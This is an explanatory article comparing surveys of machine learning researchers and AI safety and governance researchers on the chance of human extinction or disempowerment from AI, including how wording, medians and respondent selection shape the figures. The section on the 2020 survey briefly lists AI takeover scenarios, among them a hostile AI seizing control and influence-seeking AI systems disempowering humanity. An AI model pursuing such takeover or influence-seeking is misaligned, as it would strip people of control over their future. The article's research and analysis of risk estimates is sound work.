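# How AI safety researchers and machine learning researchers estimate the probability of human extinction from AI

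## Which groups and which numbers are being compared?

For more than a decade, researchers have surveyed people who work on artificial intelligence about the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or damage nearly as bad and just as permanent. Machine learning researchers, who publish papers on how to build AI systems, have mostly given a median (middle answer) of 5%. People who work in AI safety or AI governance, doing technical or policy work to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, have given higher medians of 10%, 20%, 25% and 30%.

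The machine learning figures come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, it sent surveys to researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences, whatever their specialty. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers a fourth round, run in 2024, but writers in 2025 and 2026 were still quoting the 2023 numbers.

The safety figures come from three much smaller surveys. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed researchers at safety and governance organisations in August 2020 (the 2020 safety survey). Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put two questions to people working on long-term AI risk in May 2021 (the 2021 safety survey). In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, polled the people about to attend (the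 2026 summit survey).

| Survey | Year | Respondents | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | 2016 | 352 | 5% |
| AI Impacts survey | 2022 | 738 | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | 2,778 | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| 2020 safety survey | 2020 | 75 | 10% |
| 2021 safety survey | 2021 | 44 | 20% and 30%, on two questions |
| 2026 summit survey | 2026 | 59 | 25% |

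The respondents column overstates how many people answered the question behind each AI Impacts estimate. To keep the questionnaire short, AI Impacts gave many questions to only a random part of its sample, so the 5% for 2022 is based on 149 answers and the 5% for 2023 on 1,321.

The two groups also overlap. Some safety researchers publish at the big AI conferences, so AI Impacts invited them to take its survey too. They made up at most about a tenth of the 2023 respondents, according to a rough estimate in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The safety group includes governance and strategy staff as well as technical researchers.

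The difference in the table comes partly from real disagreement and partly from surveyors asking different questions and choosing their respondents in different ways. Telling these apart requires a few definitions.

### Extinction, disempowerment and existential catastrophe

Extinction means that every human is dead. Disempowerment means that people are alive but have lost control over what happens to them. AI Impacts asked about the two together, as "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" ("extinction or disempowerment" for short).

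Existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett adapted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition for their survey, which covers human extinction and any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. They explicitly included a future in which humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls drastically and permanently short of what it could have been.

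If AI systems ran every government, army and company, and eight billion people lived on, perhaps comfortably, but with no say in anything important and no way of ever regaining it, humanity would be disempowered but not extinct. This outcome counts under the AI Impacts wording for anyone who thinks it severe enough to group with extinction. It is an existential catastrophe if most of humanity's potential has been lost, and people who work on the subject disagree about whether it has. One respondent to the 2026 summit survey put extinction below 10%, saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and said that such a future might not be bad. With the same beliefs, this person would give quite different probabilities for extinction, disempowerment and existential catastrophe.

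An outcome can also count as an existential catastrophe without counting as human disempowerment. If a dictator used AI to make a worldwide tyranny permanent, many people would call that an existential catastrophe, even though a human would still be in charge.

Gizmodo's headline *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* overstates what the respondents said. Their 5% was the chance of extinction or disempowerment. A consistent respondent can't give extinction alone a higher chance than that, because the combined outcome includes it. AI Impacts never asked about extinction alone, so nobody can work out how much of the 5% is for extinction.

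### Medians, means and odds

The median is the middle answer when the answers are ordered from lowest to highest. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of answers. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 12%, the median is 5% and the mean is 6%. If the last person answered 92% instead, the median would still be 5%, but the mean would be 22%.

Real answers to this question look much more like the second set. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2023 survey found a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment and a mean of 16.2%. A minority of very worried respondents pulled the mean up. The safety surveys show the same pattern, with a median of 10% and a mean of 23% in 2020.

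Comparing one group's mean with the other's median can make the wrong group look more worried. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, gives 14.4% as AI researchers' mean estimate of extinction risk within 100 years. The mean is correct, though it is for extinction or disempowerment. It is higher than the 10% median from the 2020 safety survey, but the machine learning researchers' median was only 5%. The median is the better guide to what a typical member of each group thinks.

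A median of 5% means that at least half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more, not that 5% of researchers expect disaster. The Astral Codex Ten post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* makes this mistake when it says that 5% of the experts in the first AI Impacts survey predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 about "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction, 57.8% of respondents gave at least 5%, 38% gave at least 10%, and about one in ten gave at least 25%. Writers who want a more alarming number from the same survey can quote the 38%, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) does in arguing for a halt to the race to build superintelligence.

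The size of the gap between two probabilities depends on how we measure it. Subtraction works badly near zero. Going from 5% to 25% and going from 45% to 65% are both rises of 20 percentage points, but the first is a much bigger change of mind. With division, the result depends on whether we compare the chances of disaster or the chances of avoiding it. A 25% chance of disaster is five times a 5% chance, but the corresponding chances of avoiding it, 75% and 95%, differ by a factor of only about 1.3.

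The odds ratio avoids both problems. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), so 25% is odds of 1 to 3 and 5% is odds of 1 to 19. The odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's:

(0.25 / 0.75) ÷ (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 6.3

The odds ratio is the same size whether we ask about disaster or its absence. It also measures the evidence needed to change someone's estimate. To move from 5% to 25% by the rules of probability, a person would need to see something 6.3 times as likely to turn up if disaster is coming as if it isn't. The safety researchers' medians of 10%, 20% and 30% give odds ratios of about 2.1, 4.8 and 8.1 against the machine learning researchers' 5%. Even before matching the surveys' questions, the gap could be anything from modest to large depending on which safety survey one picks.

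### Who answers

A survey's response rate is the share of invited people who take part. In 2023 AI Impacts reached 18,459 working email addresses and got 2,778 responses (15%). Clarke, Carlier and Schuett heard back from 75 of 135 people (56%), and Bensinger from 44 of roughly 117 (38%).

A low response rate can leave a survey open to non-response bias, which arises when the people who answer hold different views from the people who don't. For example, a field might have 1,000 researchers, 100 of them worried about AI and 900 not. If half of the worried researchers and a tenth of the others fill in the survey, there will be 50 worried responses and 90 unworried ones. Worried researchers would then make up 36% of the sample but only 10% of the field. If both groups responded at the same rate, even a low one, the sample would on average have the same mix of views as the field.

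AI Impacts distinguishes two ways a survey can miss people's views. People can ignore the whole survey, or they can start it and skip the questions they find silly. Surveyors can easily check for skipped questions by counting the blanks, but the views of people who never responded are much harder to check.

The results also depend on who was invited. Even if everyone at the Summit on Existential Security had responded, leaving no non-response bias, the result would describe only people who attend a summit on existential security. Most of them had presumably already decided that the risk was worth devoting their careers to.

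### Five ways in which two questions can differ

Two questions about AI and human extinction can differ in the outcome, the cause, the time horizon, the conditions respondents are asked to assume, and the answer format, even when the same people answer both. All five differences appear among the surveys in the table.

The estimated outcomes include extinction or disempowerment, existential catastrophe, and "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Bensinger used a different outcome, a future worth far less overall than the one humanity could have had.

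The estimates cover different causes. AI Impacts asked some people about "future AI advances" in general and others about human inability to control advanced AI. The 10% in the table comes from the second question. Bensinger's 20% is for harm from too little technical safety research, and his 30% is for harm from AI systems that don't do what the people deploying them intended. The 2026 summit question was about the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 from any cause, so an outcome caused by nuclear war or an engineered plague would count. Given the audience, most respondents probably had AI in mind, but the 25% is not strictly an estimate of risk from AI.

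That question had a deadline of 2100. One version of the AI Impacts question had a limit of 100 years, and others had none. A longer period can only add risk, so the questions without a time limit should get higher answers, all else equal.

The conditions attached to an estimate are easy to overlook. The 5% in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first AI Impacts survey, answers a question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, which AI Impacts defines as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2023 version of that question, respondents had to assume that such machines will exist at some point. A respondent who sees a 50% chance that anyone ever builds them, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if so, would answer 10% under that assumption. If she didn't have to make it, her answer would be 5% plus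 whatever risk she sees in weaker systems.

AI Impacts let respondents type in any number, while Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had them pick from a list of percentages. Respondents can take a list as a hint about which answers are sensible.

Surveys usually differ in several of these ways at once, as well as in who responds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience of a Harvard event answered a lightly edited version of the AI Impacts question. The median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% in the 2023 survey. The paper lists likely reasons for the gap: the audience had chosen to come and was a different population, the question had an extra parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded", people picked ranges instead of typing numbers, and more than two years of AI progress had passed. Most of the gap is presumably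 due to who attends such events, but comparing the two medians isn't enough to establish that.

### Why the comparison matters

People publicly quote both sets of numbers as what "experts" or "AI researchers" think. In January 2024, the AI Impacts result led to headlines such as the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, said he regretted taking part in the survey because the questions didn't specify how AI would kill everyone. Grace countered that it is important to know whether most AI researchers see existential risk as a concern.

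In September 2026 the numbers in the news came from different people. Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning about extinction, and others at the leading AI companies joined in. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) presented them as "AI experts". Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* took its figure, which covered the next ten years, from one Anthropic safety researcher. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reported that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. The coverage also confused extinction with other outcomes again. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who was describing an irreversible loss of control.

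The 5% figure from 2024 was the median estimate among researchers across machine learning as a whole, and it covered extinction or disempowerment. The "more than 10%" figure from 2026 was one safety researcher's estimate of the chance of extinction alone within a decade. Because the two figures come from different groups and measure different outcomes, they don't show that experts doubled their estimate.

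It isn't obvious which group should be called experts. Machine learning researchers know the technology, but Grace and colleagues note that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Safety researchers have spent far longer on the question, but people who find it absurd don't take jobs in AI safety. The two groups may also be moving closer together. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development. Sandle took this as a sign that unease had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. Judging that claim requires knowing who answered the survey and how far apart the two groups were to begin with.

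## What have machine learning researchers answered?

The median probability that researchers gave for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in each of the first three rounds of the AI Impacts survey, even though ChatGPT launched between the second and third. The mean, however, rose and then fell. Respondents also gave higher answers to a narrow question about extinction than to a broad one, and a different team that surveyed researchers from the same conferences found a median of 2%.

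### Whom AI Impacts asked

For the 2016 round, Grace and four colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the top machine learning conferences. They got 352 responses, a rate of 21%, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts again surveyed authors from the same two conferences. Another team wanted to survey the same authors, so the two teams split the list at random. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that the organisers contacted about 4,271 people. Of these, 738 (17%) responded and 536 finished the survey.

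The 2023 round was much bigger. AI Impacts added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the Journal of Machine Learning Research, and collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published at any of the six venues in 2022. It found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but about 8% of the addresses failed. The response rate was 15%, slightly lower than in 2022, but this time 95% of the respondents finished. The extra venues don't seem to have changed the results much. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, 58% of the total, held very similar opinions to the full sample.

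AI Impacts paid people to take its survey, which took about 16 minutes, hoping to attract researchers with no special interest in the topic. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a pilot with two groups of 1,003 people each, drawn at random from the list. The organisers offered one group $50 and the other nothing. The group offered $50 responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts then offered $50 to everyone.

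The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so that people who worry about AI would have no particular reason to click. Some researchers objected to the questions once they saw them. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read them and declined to take part.

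In 2023 every respondent got a general question about how advanced AI will turn out, and then one of three questions about extinction or disempowerment, chosen at random. Because the choice was random, the three groups should on average hold the same views, so any difference between their answers would come from either the wording or chance.

### Dividing 100% among five outcomes

The general question is the only one about extremely bad outcomes that AI Impacts asked in all of the first three rounds. Respondents must assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point. They then divide 100% among five outcomes for its overall long-run impact on humanity. The best is "extremely good", with fast-growing human flourishing as the example, and the worst is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

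| Outcome | Mean 2016 | Mean 2022 | Mean 2023 | Median 2022 | Median 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 27% | 24% | 23% | 10% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 26% | 29% | 20% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 18% | 21% | 15% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 14% | 17% | 18% | 10% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 9% | 14% | 9% | 5% | 5% |

Each person's answers had to add up to 100%, so the means in each column add up to about 100%. The medians don't, because the median answer for each outcome usually comes from a different person. The 2023 medians add up to only 75%.

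The median probability researchers gave to the best outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in the later rounds, while the median for the worst outcome stayed at 5%.

AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) compares the full spread of answers in 2016 and 2022, and shows that opinions changed outside the middle of the range. The share of respondents who gave the worst outcome at least a 50% chance tripled, from 3% to 9%. Their answers contributed at least 4.5 percentage points of the 14% mean in 2022. A quarter of the 2022 respondents gave the worst outcome no chance.

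In 2023 the mean fell five points, back to 9%, and the share of people who gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The drop in the mean is too large to put down to chance. Even if every respondent had answered either 0% or 100%, which would make the means as noisy as possible, a five-point drop would be about three times the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between two samples.

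It isn't clear what caused the drop. Researchers may have become less worried, although over the same period their combined forecast for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. AI Impacts had also changed the order of some questions, and far fewer people quit the survey partway through. Answers to the questions that mention extinction directly did not fall by a comparable amount, which makes it less likely that researchers really changed their minds.

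In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave the best outcome at least a 5% chance. Grace and colleagues take the wide spread of answers as a sign that no evidence known to all experts makes the worst outcome either certain or implausible.

### Asking about extinction directly

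The category "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" is vague. Some respondents might count only human extinction, while others might include a world war or a permanent dictatorship. To find out what respondents meant, AI Impacts added two questions with more explicit wording in 2022 and a third in 2023.

All three questions begin with "What probability do you put on" and then name a possible cause of extinction or disempowerment. The differences are small:

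- The any-cause question gives the cause as "future AI advances".
- The control question gives it as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
- The 100-year question repeats the any-cause question and adds "within the next 100 years" at the end.

Respondents don't have to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist for any of these.

| Question | Answers 2022 | Median 2022 | Mean 2022 | Answers 2023 | Median 2023 | Mean 2023 | Gave at least 10% in 2023 |
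|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Control | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100 years | not asked | – | – | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The results for 2022 and 2023 are very close, which no one could have counted on. The 2022 means came from only 149 and 162 answers, so they could easily have been off by three or four percentage points.

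Grace and colleagues also report the range covered by the middle half of the answers, which shows how much researchers disagree. For the any-cause question in 2023, the median was 5% and this range was 19 percentage points wide, so a quarter of respondents must have answered about 20% or more. For the control question, the range was 29 points wide, so a quarter of that group answered about 30% or more. A quarter of machine learning researchers therefore gave answers at least as high as those of many safety researchers.

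The mean for the 100-year question was only 1.8 percentage points lower than for the any-cause question, which had no deadline. A deadline should lower the estimate, but this difference is small enough to be chance. Taken at face value, the two means imply that these researchers place almost nine tenths of the risk within the next century.

AI Impacts hoped the direct questions would show what people meant by "extremely bad". The medians were 5% or 10%, close to the 5% on the general question, so Grace and colleagues suggest that most "extremely bad" answers were about extinction or disempowerment rather than some lesser disaster.

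The means fit this less well. In 2022 they were close, at 14% for the general question and 15.7% for the any-cause question. In 2023 they were 9% and 16.2%. The general question should have the higher mean, because its "extremely bad" category should include extinction and possibly more, and because it has respondents assume that very powerful AI will exist. Some people may expect a catastrophe from weaker systems, or may not regard disempowerment as extremely bad, but it's hard to believe there are enough of them to nearly double the mean. More likely, people give a lower number when they have to divide 100% among five outcomes than when they enter a single probability.

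### Why the control question scored higher

The median answer to the control question was 10% in both years, and the median answer to the any-cause question was 5%. These medians look contradictory. Human extinction from a failure to control advanced AI is only one part of what the any-cause question covers, so it can't be more likely than human extinction from AI overall.

No individual respondent contradicted themselves, though, because each question went to a different random group. AI Impacts offers two explanations. One is that the two groups' medians differ by chance. The other is the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it matches a picture in one's head. Extinction from losing control of a powerful AI is a familiar story, so people may find it more likely than extinction from "future AI advances", which is more abstract but includes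 the first possibility.

Most of the difference in the medians comes from respondents' preference for round numbers. Many answer exactly 5% or exactly 10%, and few answer anything in between, so a small shift in answers can move the median from one to the other. In 2023, 47% of the people who got the any-cause question answered 10% or more, compared with 51% for the control question.

The median can double when only four researchers out of 100 change their answers. In a hypothetical survey of 100 researchers, the median is the average of the two middle answers when all the answers are ranked from lowest to highest. If the answers near the middle are all either 5% or 10%, and 47 researchers answered 10% or more, both middle answers are 5% and so is the median. If four more researchers switch from 5% to 10%, both middle answers become 10%, and the median rises to 10%.

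That explains why the medians are so far apart, but not why the means, which don't depend on where the middle of the line falls, also differ. In 2023 the gap between the means was 3.2 points, or about 2.7 standard errors. If the wording made no difference, a gap this large would turn up less than once in a hundred surveys. The 2022 means differ in the same direction, by 4.8 points. So naming a specific danger probably does make people rate it a little higher, but the effect is much smaller than it looks from the jump in the median from 5% to 10%.

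On both questions, about half of the machine learning researchers who responded put the risk at 10% or more. This summarizes their answers better than the headline figure, which could have been either 5% or 10% depending on how a few percent of the sample answered.

### The survey that found 2%

Baobao Zhang, a co-author of the 2016 survey, ran a follow-up with six colleagues in 2019 and published it in 2022 as *Forecasting AI Progress*. They surveyed researchers from the same two conferences, ICML and NeurIPS. According to Grace and colleagues, they sent the survey to 2,652 people who had published there in 2018, and 524 (20%) took part.

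Zhang and colleagues used the same five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", and again gave human extinction as the example of the worst. The median probabilities, from best outcome to worst, were 20%, 27%, 16%, 10% and 2%. The median for the worst outcome was less than half the median AI Impacts found in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

Changes in the survey questions are a more likely explanation for the 2019 results than the field becoming calmer and then returning to exactly its old level of worry by 2022. AI Impacts points out that Zhang and colleagues reworded many of the questions and changed the definition of high-level machine intelligence, so respondents were dividing their 100% among the outcomes of a somewhat different technology. For this reason, AI Impacts doesn't treat much of the 2019 data as directly comparable with its own.

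Round numbers may have contributed to the change here as well. When many people answer 0%, 1% or 5%, a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 2%. Comparing the means would be a better test, as it was for the control question.

Still, the difference between 5% and 2% is large by the standards of this subject. The odds ratio is about 2.6, compared with 2.1 between the 2020 safety survey's 10% and the machine learning researchers' 5%. The results of two surveys of the same kind of researcher, with the same five outcomes, can therefore differ by more than the smallest gap between machine learning researchers and safety researchers.

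Other surveys of the field have asked questions whose answers are harder to compare. Michael and colleagues asked people who had published at computational linguistics conferences whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Grace and colleagues report that 36% of the 327 participants agreed. This neither confirms nor contradicts the 5% median, since people who give a 5% estimate might disagree about whether that makes the catastrophe plausible.

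### Differences within the field

The answers to the AI Impacts questions don't depend much on whether a person works in a university or a company. In 2023, both groups had a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. Answers differed more by region, with a median of 10% among people who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia and 5% among those who had done it in North America or Europe. This difference may be smaller than it looks, because the median moves easily between 5% and 10%. Grace and colleagues also found that people who had thought more about the issue gave higher answers.

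Senior researchers gave much the same answers as everyone else, at least when seniority is measured by citations. AI Impacts counted how many people in each group put 5% or more on the "extremely bad" outcome:

| Group | Gave at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 57.8% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59.0% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56.3% |
| 10 or more years in their current field | 51.4% |
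| 20 or more years in their current field | 48.0% |

Researchers with long careers were a little less worried, but nearly half of those with 20 years in the field gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

The respondents' other answers are mixed evidence of whether they meant the 5% estimate seriously. In 2023, 70% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more than it did, up from 49% in 2016. AI Impacts also showed them the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system would give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want, and 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field.

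But the researchers didn't generally think it more valuable to work on Russell's problem today than on other problems in AI. And 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks are due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research.

AI Impacts asked respondents how much concern eleven possible dangers deserve over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserves substantial or extreme concern. Grace and colleagues ranked the dangers by how many respondents chose extreme concern, and a catastrophe from a powerful AI system with badly set goals came seventh.

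A researcher could give these answers and still sincerely estimate a 5% chance of extinction. Someone can think a disaster is unlikely, want more people working on it, and believe that most of the public worry comes from confusion. But the answers suggest that for many machine learning researchers, extinction is one concern among several, and not the one they think about most.

### Publication and the 2024 round

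Grace and colleagues published the 2023 results as a preprint in January 2024. The peer-reviewed version, published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in October 2025, also covers the 2022 round and has the same medians for extinction or disempowerment as the preprint.

AI Impacts took longer to release the 2024 results, and still described them as "coming soon" in the FAQ it posted in late 2025.

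## What have safety and governance researchers answered?

The median estimates from safety and governance researchers were between 5% and 30% on six questions about catastrophe, asked across three surveys. The mean was higher than the median on every question, as it was for machine learning researchers.

| Survey | Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 safety survey | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% | 23% |
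| 2020 safety survey | The same, within 50 years | 5% | 12% |
| 2020 safety survey | The same, at any time, if longtermists and their allies did no more safety work | 25% | 32% |
| 2021 safety survey | Future worth drastically less because of too little technical safety research | 20% | 30% |
| 2021 safety survey | Future worth drastically less because AI systems don't do what their deployers intended | 30% | 40% |
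| 2026 summit survey | Human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

The 2020 and 2021 surveys both predate ChatGPT, and they aren't fully independent. Bensinger wrote to four organisations that Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had written to nine months earlier, so some people probably took both.

### The 2020 survey

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett invited 135 people whom they considered prominent in AI safety or governance to take a survey. The surveyors wanted people who had taken the time to form their own views on existential risk from AI. The invitees came from about a dozen organisations with quite different outlooks, though some worked independently. The organisations included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and Mila, a large academic institute for machine learning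 in Montreal, as well as university centres, think tanks and Open Philanthropy, a major funder of safety research. Seventy-five people replied (56%), a far higher rate than in any of the first three AI Impacts rounds.

In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett reported on how an AI catastrophe might come about, not how likely one is. They published shortened results and offered the full version on request. Clarke released the overall probabilities separately, in a forum comment about why Bensinger's survey had produced higher numbers.

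The comment gave medians and means but no individual answers. The median of 10% and mean of 23% still show that a large group of respondents gave estimates well above 10%. Half of the respondents answered 10% or less, so they contribute at most 5 percentage points to the mean. The other half must contribute at least 18 points, so their average answer was at least 36%.

The survey's broad definition of existential catastrophe also included disasters in which AI was only one factor, as long as they wouldn't have happened without it. A catastrophe counted only if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Clarke suspected that some respondents had skipped the definition and answered about extinction alone, which would make the median too low for the question as written.

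The median and mean estimates for the next 50 years were both about half of those with no deadline, so in 2020 these researchers placed about half of the risk after 2070.

The remaining question asked respondents to imagine that AI safety and governance lost all work and funding from people sympathetic to longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a moral priority), effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) or the closely related rationality community. The median estimate rose to 25% and the mean to 32%.

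Judging by the mean answers, respondents thought this work would cut the risk from 32% to 23%. Many of them were presumably doing the work themselves, which gave them a personal reason to think it effective. But the answers also show that respondents assumed a good deal of safety work would continue when they gave the 10% median, so it doesn't measure how dangerous AI would be if nobody tried to make it safe.

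### How the catastrophe would happen

Most of the 2020 survey was about scenarios. Respondents had to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and then estimate the probability of each of these causes:

- A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to take over the world. The survey called this the "Superintelligence" scenario, after a book by Bostrom.
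- Training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence. Once they are capable enough, they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or lose all influence over the future.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
- Humans fight a war that becomes an existential catastrophe only because of advances in AI.
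- Someone deliberately misuses AI, outside such a war.

An option for other scenarios had the highest median, at 20%, while the five named scenarios had medians between 10% and 12.5%. Most of the other scenarios that respondents described in their comments had never appeared in public.

The median respondent put a total of 50% on the three scenarios in which AI systems have the wrong goals. Very roughly, then, half of the 10% is for these scenarios and half is for war, misuse and everything else. One of the three requires only that humanity lose some of its influence, a milder outcome than disempowerment.

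Respondents disagreed more than these medians suggest. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, yet 64% of respondents gave at least three scenarios no more than 10% each. Most respondents (69%) also said they now thought the "Superintelligence" scenario less likely than they had in their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues note that these respondents may have come to expect some other disaster to happen first, rather than having found a flaw in the argument for the scenario.

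Respondents also rated their confidence in their answers from 0 ("completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly") to 6 (as certain as one would be about the odds of a fair die). The median rating was 2. Clarke and colleagues present this as uncertainty about which scenarios are most likely. Respondents were probably not very sure of their overall estimates either, though a person can be more confident about the overall risk than about how it divides among scenarios. Clarke and colleagues also wrote that they would do many things differently if they ran the survey again.

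### The 2021 survey

Bensinger's survey, which ran from May 3 to May 26, 2021, was much shorter. He sent it directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. He also asked contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university research centres to pass it on to colleagues who worked on long-term AI topics. About 117 people received it (the contacts had to estimate how many of their colleagues qualified), and 44 replied, a response rate of about 38%.

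Both questions asked for the chance that the future will turn out to be worth "drastically less than it could have been". They differed in the cause:

- The research question gave it as "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research".
- The intentions question gave it as AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended.

For the research question, Bensinger asked people to compare our future with that of a world as similar to ours as possible, except that it puts an enormous effort into technical safety. His example was ten thousand top researchers, running as software copies of human brains, who work on the problem for 200 years of their own time before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Someone who thinks AI will go badly even after all that research should therefore give a low answer to the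 research question and a high one to the intentions question.

The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means about 30% and 40%. Unlike Clarke and colleagues, Bensinger published every response, with the names removed. The following pairs come from people who explained their answers:

| Research question | Intentions question | What the respondent added |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9% | 2% | The low answers don't come from doubt about AGI, which humanity has a 94% chance of achieving |
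| 10% | 5% | A truly massive research effort might also fix failures of coordination between people |
| 20% | 50% | Work on how AI is deployed is very important and doesn't count as technical research |
| 20% | 90% | Technical research is necessary but not sufficient |
| 73% | 70% | Some AI dangers other than wrong goals have technical solutions |
| 98% | 96% | There is a remote chance that people will deliberately save a small part of the future's value |

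Respondents with low and high estimates don't seem to disagree about whether powerful AI is coming. The respondent who answered 2% was almost sure that it is, but expected it to go well. Bensinger noticed that people with high estimates left far more comments, so the comments aren't a fair sample of the field.

Some of the disagreement came from how people read the questions. One respondent answered 50% to the intentions question but would have said about 15% on a narrower reading. The broad reading included futures that go badly because nobody ever builds AI good enough to do what people want, which is not usually what people mean by AI risk. Another respondent answered 56% but would have said 38% if the question was meant literally.

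"Drastically less" is vague as well. When a reader asked what it meant, Bensinger replied that losing 10% of humanity's total potential would count as an existential catastrophe. The reader could imagine longtermists who would see a future with 90% of the possible value as basically a win. People with these two views could expect the same future and give very different answers.

### Bensinger's forecast about his colleagues

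Bensinger ran the survey partly to test his 2017 prediction that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would give a probability of more than 10% to roughly the outcome in the research question. Of the 19 respondents who named one of those organisations and did technical or strategy research, only 11 (58%) did so. He said this cast doubt on his original claim, although opinions in the field had probably also shifted since 2017.

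The strength of the evidence against the forecast depends on which researchers are counted. If 80% of such researchers held that view, a random sample of 19 would include 11 or fewer who did only about 2% of the time, which is fairly strong evidence against the forecast. But among technical researchers alone, 10 of 15 (67%) held it, and a result that low would occur about one time in six.

At least two of the technical researchers who fell short of the threshold answered exactly 10%. If Bensinger had predicted answers of "10% or more" instead of "more than 10%", at least 12 of the 15 (80%) would have matched the prediction. So the preference for round numbers that moves the machine learning researchers' median between 5% and 10% also affects safety researchers' results.

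Other people in the field made the opposite mistake and underestimated the results. Bensinger invited readers to forecast the results before looking at them. Another reader later compared six people's forecasts, and five had guessed too low a median for the research question. Clarke guessed 5% for both questions, even though the 2020 survey had found 10%. Safety researchers evidently didn't have a good idea of what their colleagues believed.

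The two surveys differed in their wording, answer options and mix of organisations, any of which could have made the 2021 results higher. Bensinger also warned that respondents might have given higher answers because they knew the person asking worked at MIRI and thought the risk was high.

### The 2026 summit survey

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security. Its poll before the 2026 summit asked attendees about risk, AI timelines and spending priorities. The organisers published results only for the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, and acknowledged that this might bias the results further. They gave no response rate.

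The organisers asked, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The median answer was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people (15%) answered 70% or more. The lowest answer in the published results was 5%, the same as the typical machine learning researcher's answer in the AI Impacts surveys.

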